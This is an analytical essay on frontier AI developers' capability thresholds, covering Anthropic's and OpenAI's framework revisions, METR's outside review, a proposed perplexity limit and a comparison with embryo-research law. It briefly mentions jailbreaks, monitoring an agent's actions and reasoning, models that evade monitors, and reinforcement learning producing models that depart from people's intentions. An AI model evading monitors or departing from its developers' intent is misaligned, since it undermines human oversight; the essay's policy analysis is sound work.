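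On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for level three so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal them. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets round a model's safeguards) than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic would soon have to meet the standard, and an outsider can't tell whether it made the change because the old standard was wrong or because it was hard to meet.

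### How the companies revised their thresholds

OpenAI said its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework gave it clearer criteria for deciding which abilities mattered most. The critical response *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cyberattacks "pretty vague" and said it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. It also said the Critical threshold for cyberattacks sounded extremely high. A model reaches that threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

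By August 2026, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before the announcement. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions and written reasoning wherever it worked as an agent. As with Claude Opus 4, the developer added safeguards without first confirming that the model had the ability.

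Anthropic was meanwhile finding its own threshold for AI research harder to apply. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded in its log of changes to the policy that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic 2026). It rewrote the whole policy two weeks later.

Anthropic had previously promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely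 enough to prepare for.

The reasoning may be sound, but the new policy changes what a threshold does. A company that could not make a model safe had to wait under the old policy, but now it has to wait only in certain circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic also stopped listing the exact controls for future levels, which it had found too rigid, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Such an argument can address dangers that nobody foresaw, but outsiders can check it less easily than a list.

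Anthropic made further changes to its threshold for automated research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company could also cross it without such a model, if AI doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, if developers normally make training nine times more effective in a year, by combining more computation with better methods, doubling the pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in a year, which would normally take two years.

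In July 2026 Anthropic considered the case where AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose the easy discoveries have run out, and researchers working alone would manage only a threefold improvement in a year, but with AI they manage the same ninefold improvement as before. AI has doubled the pace, because two successive threefold improvements make a ninefold one, but progress is no faster than it was. This does not count under the July wording, because the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might stay steady. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

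METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report for August 2026. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) states that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

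On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that model had not crossed the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, and waiting for proof would have meant deciding after the research had happened. But Anthropic did not identify the future models or publish its forecasts, so outsiders could not check the decision. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

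At this threshold, Anthropic planned to log all critical work on AI development, pursue ambitious security research and publish its findings for outside review. The plan did not include a general pause, but on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An earlier revision had made clear that Anthropic could decide for itself when to pause, which means it can also decide when to resume.

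### A proposal to limit how well models predict text

Disputes over these thresholds explain the appeal of a single number. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The evaluator takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, averages these logarithms over the whole text and reverses the sign:

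loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers usually measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

Pachocki published loss figures for thirteen OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by roughly 2 per cent a year and then by 14 per cent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026)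 thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures even though doing so helped its competitors. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI development than computation, because so much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty. Downes (2026),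 in a short commentary with the same title as the essay, called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

Downes describes the essay fairly, though a first proposal often leaves the numbers for negotiation. A more basic problem is that perplexity doesn't measure ability relative to people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even quite small language models were better than humans at predicting the next token, and those models were plainly not superintelligent. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, goes further, arguing that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". A limit on perplexity doesn't require intelligence to be a quantity, but calling perplexity a model's IQ suggests that it is.

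Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, welcoming the data but raising three objections. The measure misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another OpenAI model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's overall scale of ability, against 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first. It would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

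Kaplan's remaining objection was that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite.

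An auditor would notice that, but a less extreme version could still matter. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The natural logarithm of that probability is about −69, so these tokens add about 0.07 to the average loss. At the rate of improvement before 2026, that would hide about three years of progress.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect auditors to catch the worst attempts to get around the rule, and think developers could improve it over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it was relaxed. Still, a delay might give people time to prepare. Kaplan did not reject limits either, but wanted developers to also track a finished model's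 overall ability, how well it evades monitors and how much it speeds up AI research.

### Compared with the fourteen-day limit

Perplexity is attractive as a limit because people can agree on a number, which is also why Warnock preferred days to stages of development. But a number is a good limit only if it stays tied to what people care about. An embryo's age is closely tied to its stage of development, but two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in ability, and developers are constantly trying to get more ability from the same starting model. Tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what people care about, but people disagree about the results. Anthropic and METR could examine the same figures and still be unsure whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold.

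An embryologist who keeps an embryo past the limit commits a crime, however careful the work, whereas a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold adds safeguards and usually continues. In this respect, a threshold is more like the licence that a British laboratory needs for research before the fourteenth day, with conditions that depend on the work. Capability thresholds are also mostly a matter of company policy. California can fine a large developer for breaking the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, but the developer writes that framework, and Anthropic's is separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

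British laboratories get their embryo research licences from a separate body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which can refuse an application and inspect the premises. Even the Voluntary Licensing Authority was separate from the laboratories whose projects it judged. METR's review of Anthropic's report is a step toward this kind of outside oversight, since METR saw confidential material and published its disagreement, but METR had no power to refuse permission for anything.

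Only Parliament can change the fourteen-day limit, and it has not done so since 1990. Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Much of this revision reflects how little anyone knew in 2023. For example, Anthropic no longer thought that its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own called for stronger safeguards. Fixing that threshold in a statute would have helped nobody, but a laboratory could not have narrowed the 1990 Act eight days before an inspection.

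Anthropic's record of its changes is more open than the Warnock Committee's was. The company publishes each version with a list of what changed and usually why. It withholds some of the evidence for its decisions, but the committee never published its evidence.

### Whether thresholds make development acceptable by definition

Defenders can point out that thresholds make a company state in advance what would worry it. In May 2025 Anthropic had a commercial reason to read ambiguous results as reassuring, but its policy did not let it do so. OpenAI restricted work on one of its most advanced models because of a threshold it had written before that model existed. Both companies publish the abilities that concern them, so critics can object that persuasion should be on the list or that "significantly" is too vague, which they could not do if the companies only promised to be careful.

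One argument against thresholds is that a company may be able to proceed whatever the test shows. If the model is below the threshold, the company can proceed because the model is not dangerous enough. If it is above, the company can proceed because it has added safeguards. If the safeguards fall short, the company may be able to proceed because competitors are no safer, or it may revise the threshold. At every stage, it can truthfully report that it has complied with its safety policy. People may then take compliance to mean that the risk is acceptable, although the company decided what compliance required. Terms such as "sufficiently minimized" make this confusion easier, because they sound like measurements but contain a judgement about how much danger other people should bear.

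This objection does not show that the companies are insincere, and it would be much weaker if thresholds regularly led them to stop. Some pauses did occur in 2026. OpenAI's pause on parts of its work with Astra followed directly from its framework, which is good evidence that a threshold can restrain a company. Anthropic's pause on general releases is weaker evidence, since its policy did not clearly require one. No one outside either company had the power to decide when its pause would end.

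The thresholds are more useful as warnings than as permissions. A company's staff are often best placed to find out what its model can do, and a test they chose in advance is better than an impression formed just before a launch. They have no similar advantage in deciding how much risk the public should accept. Anthropic comes close to agreeing in its own policy, which recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.
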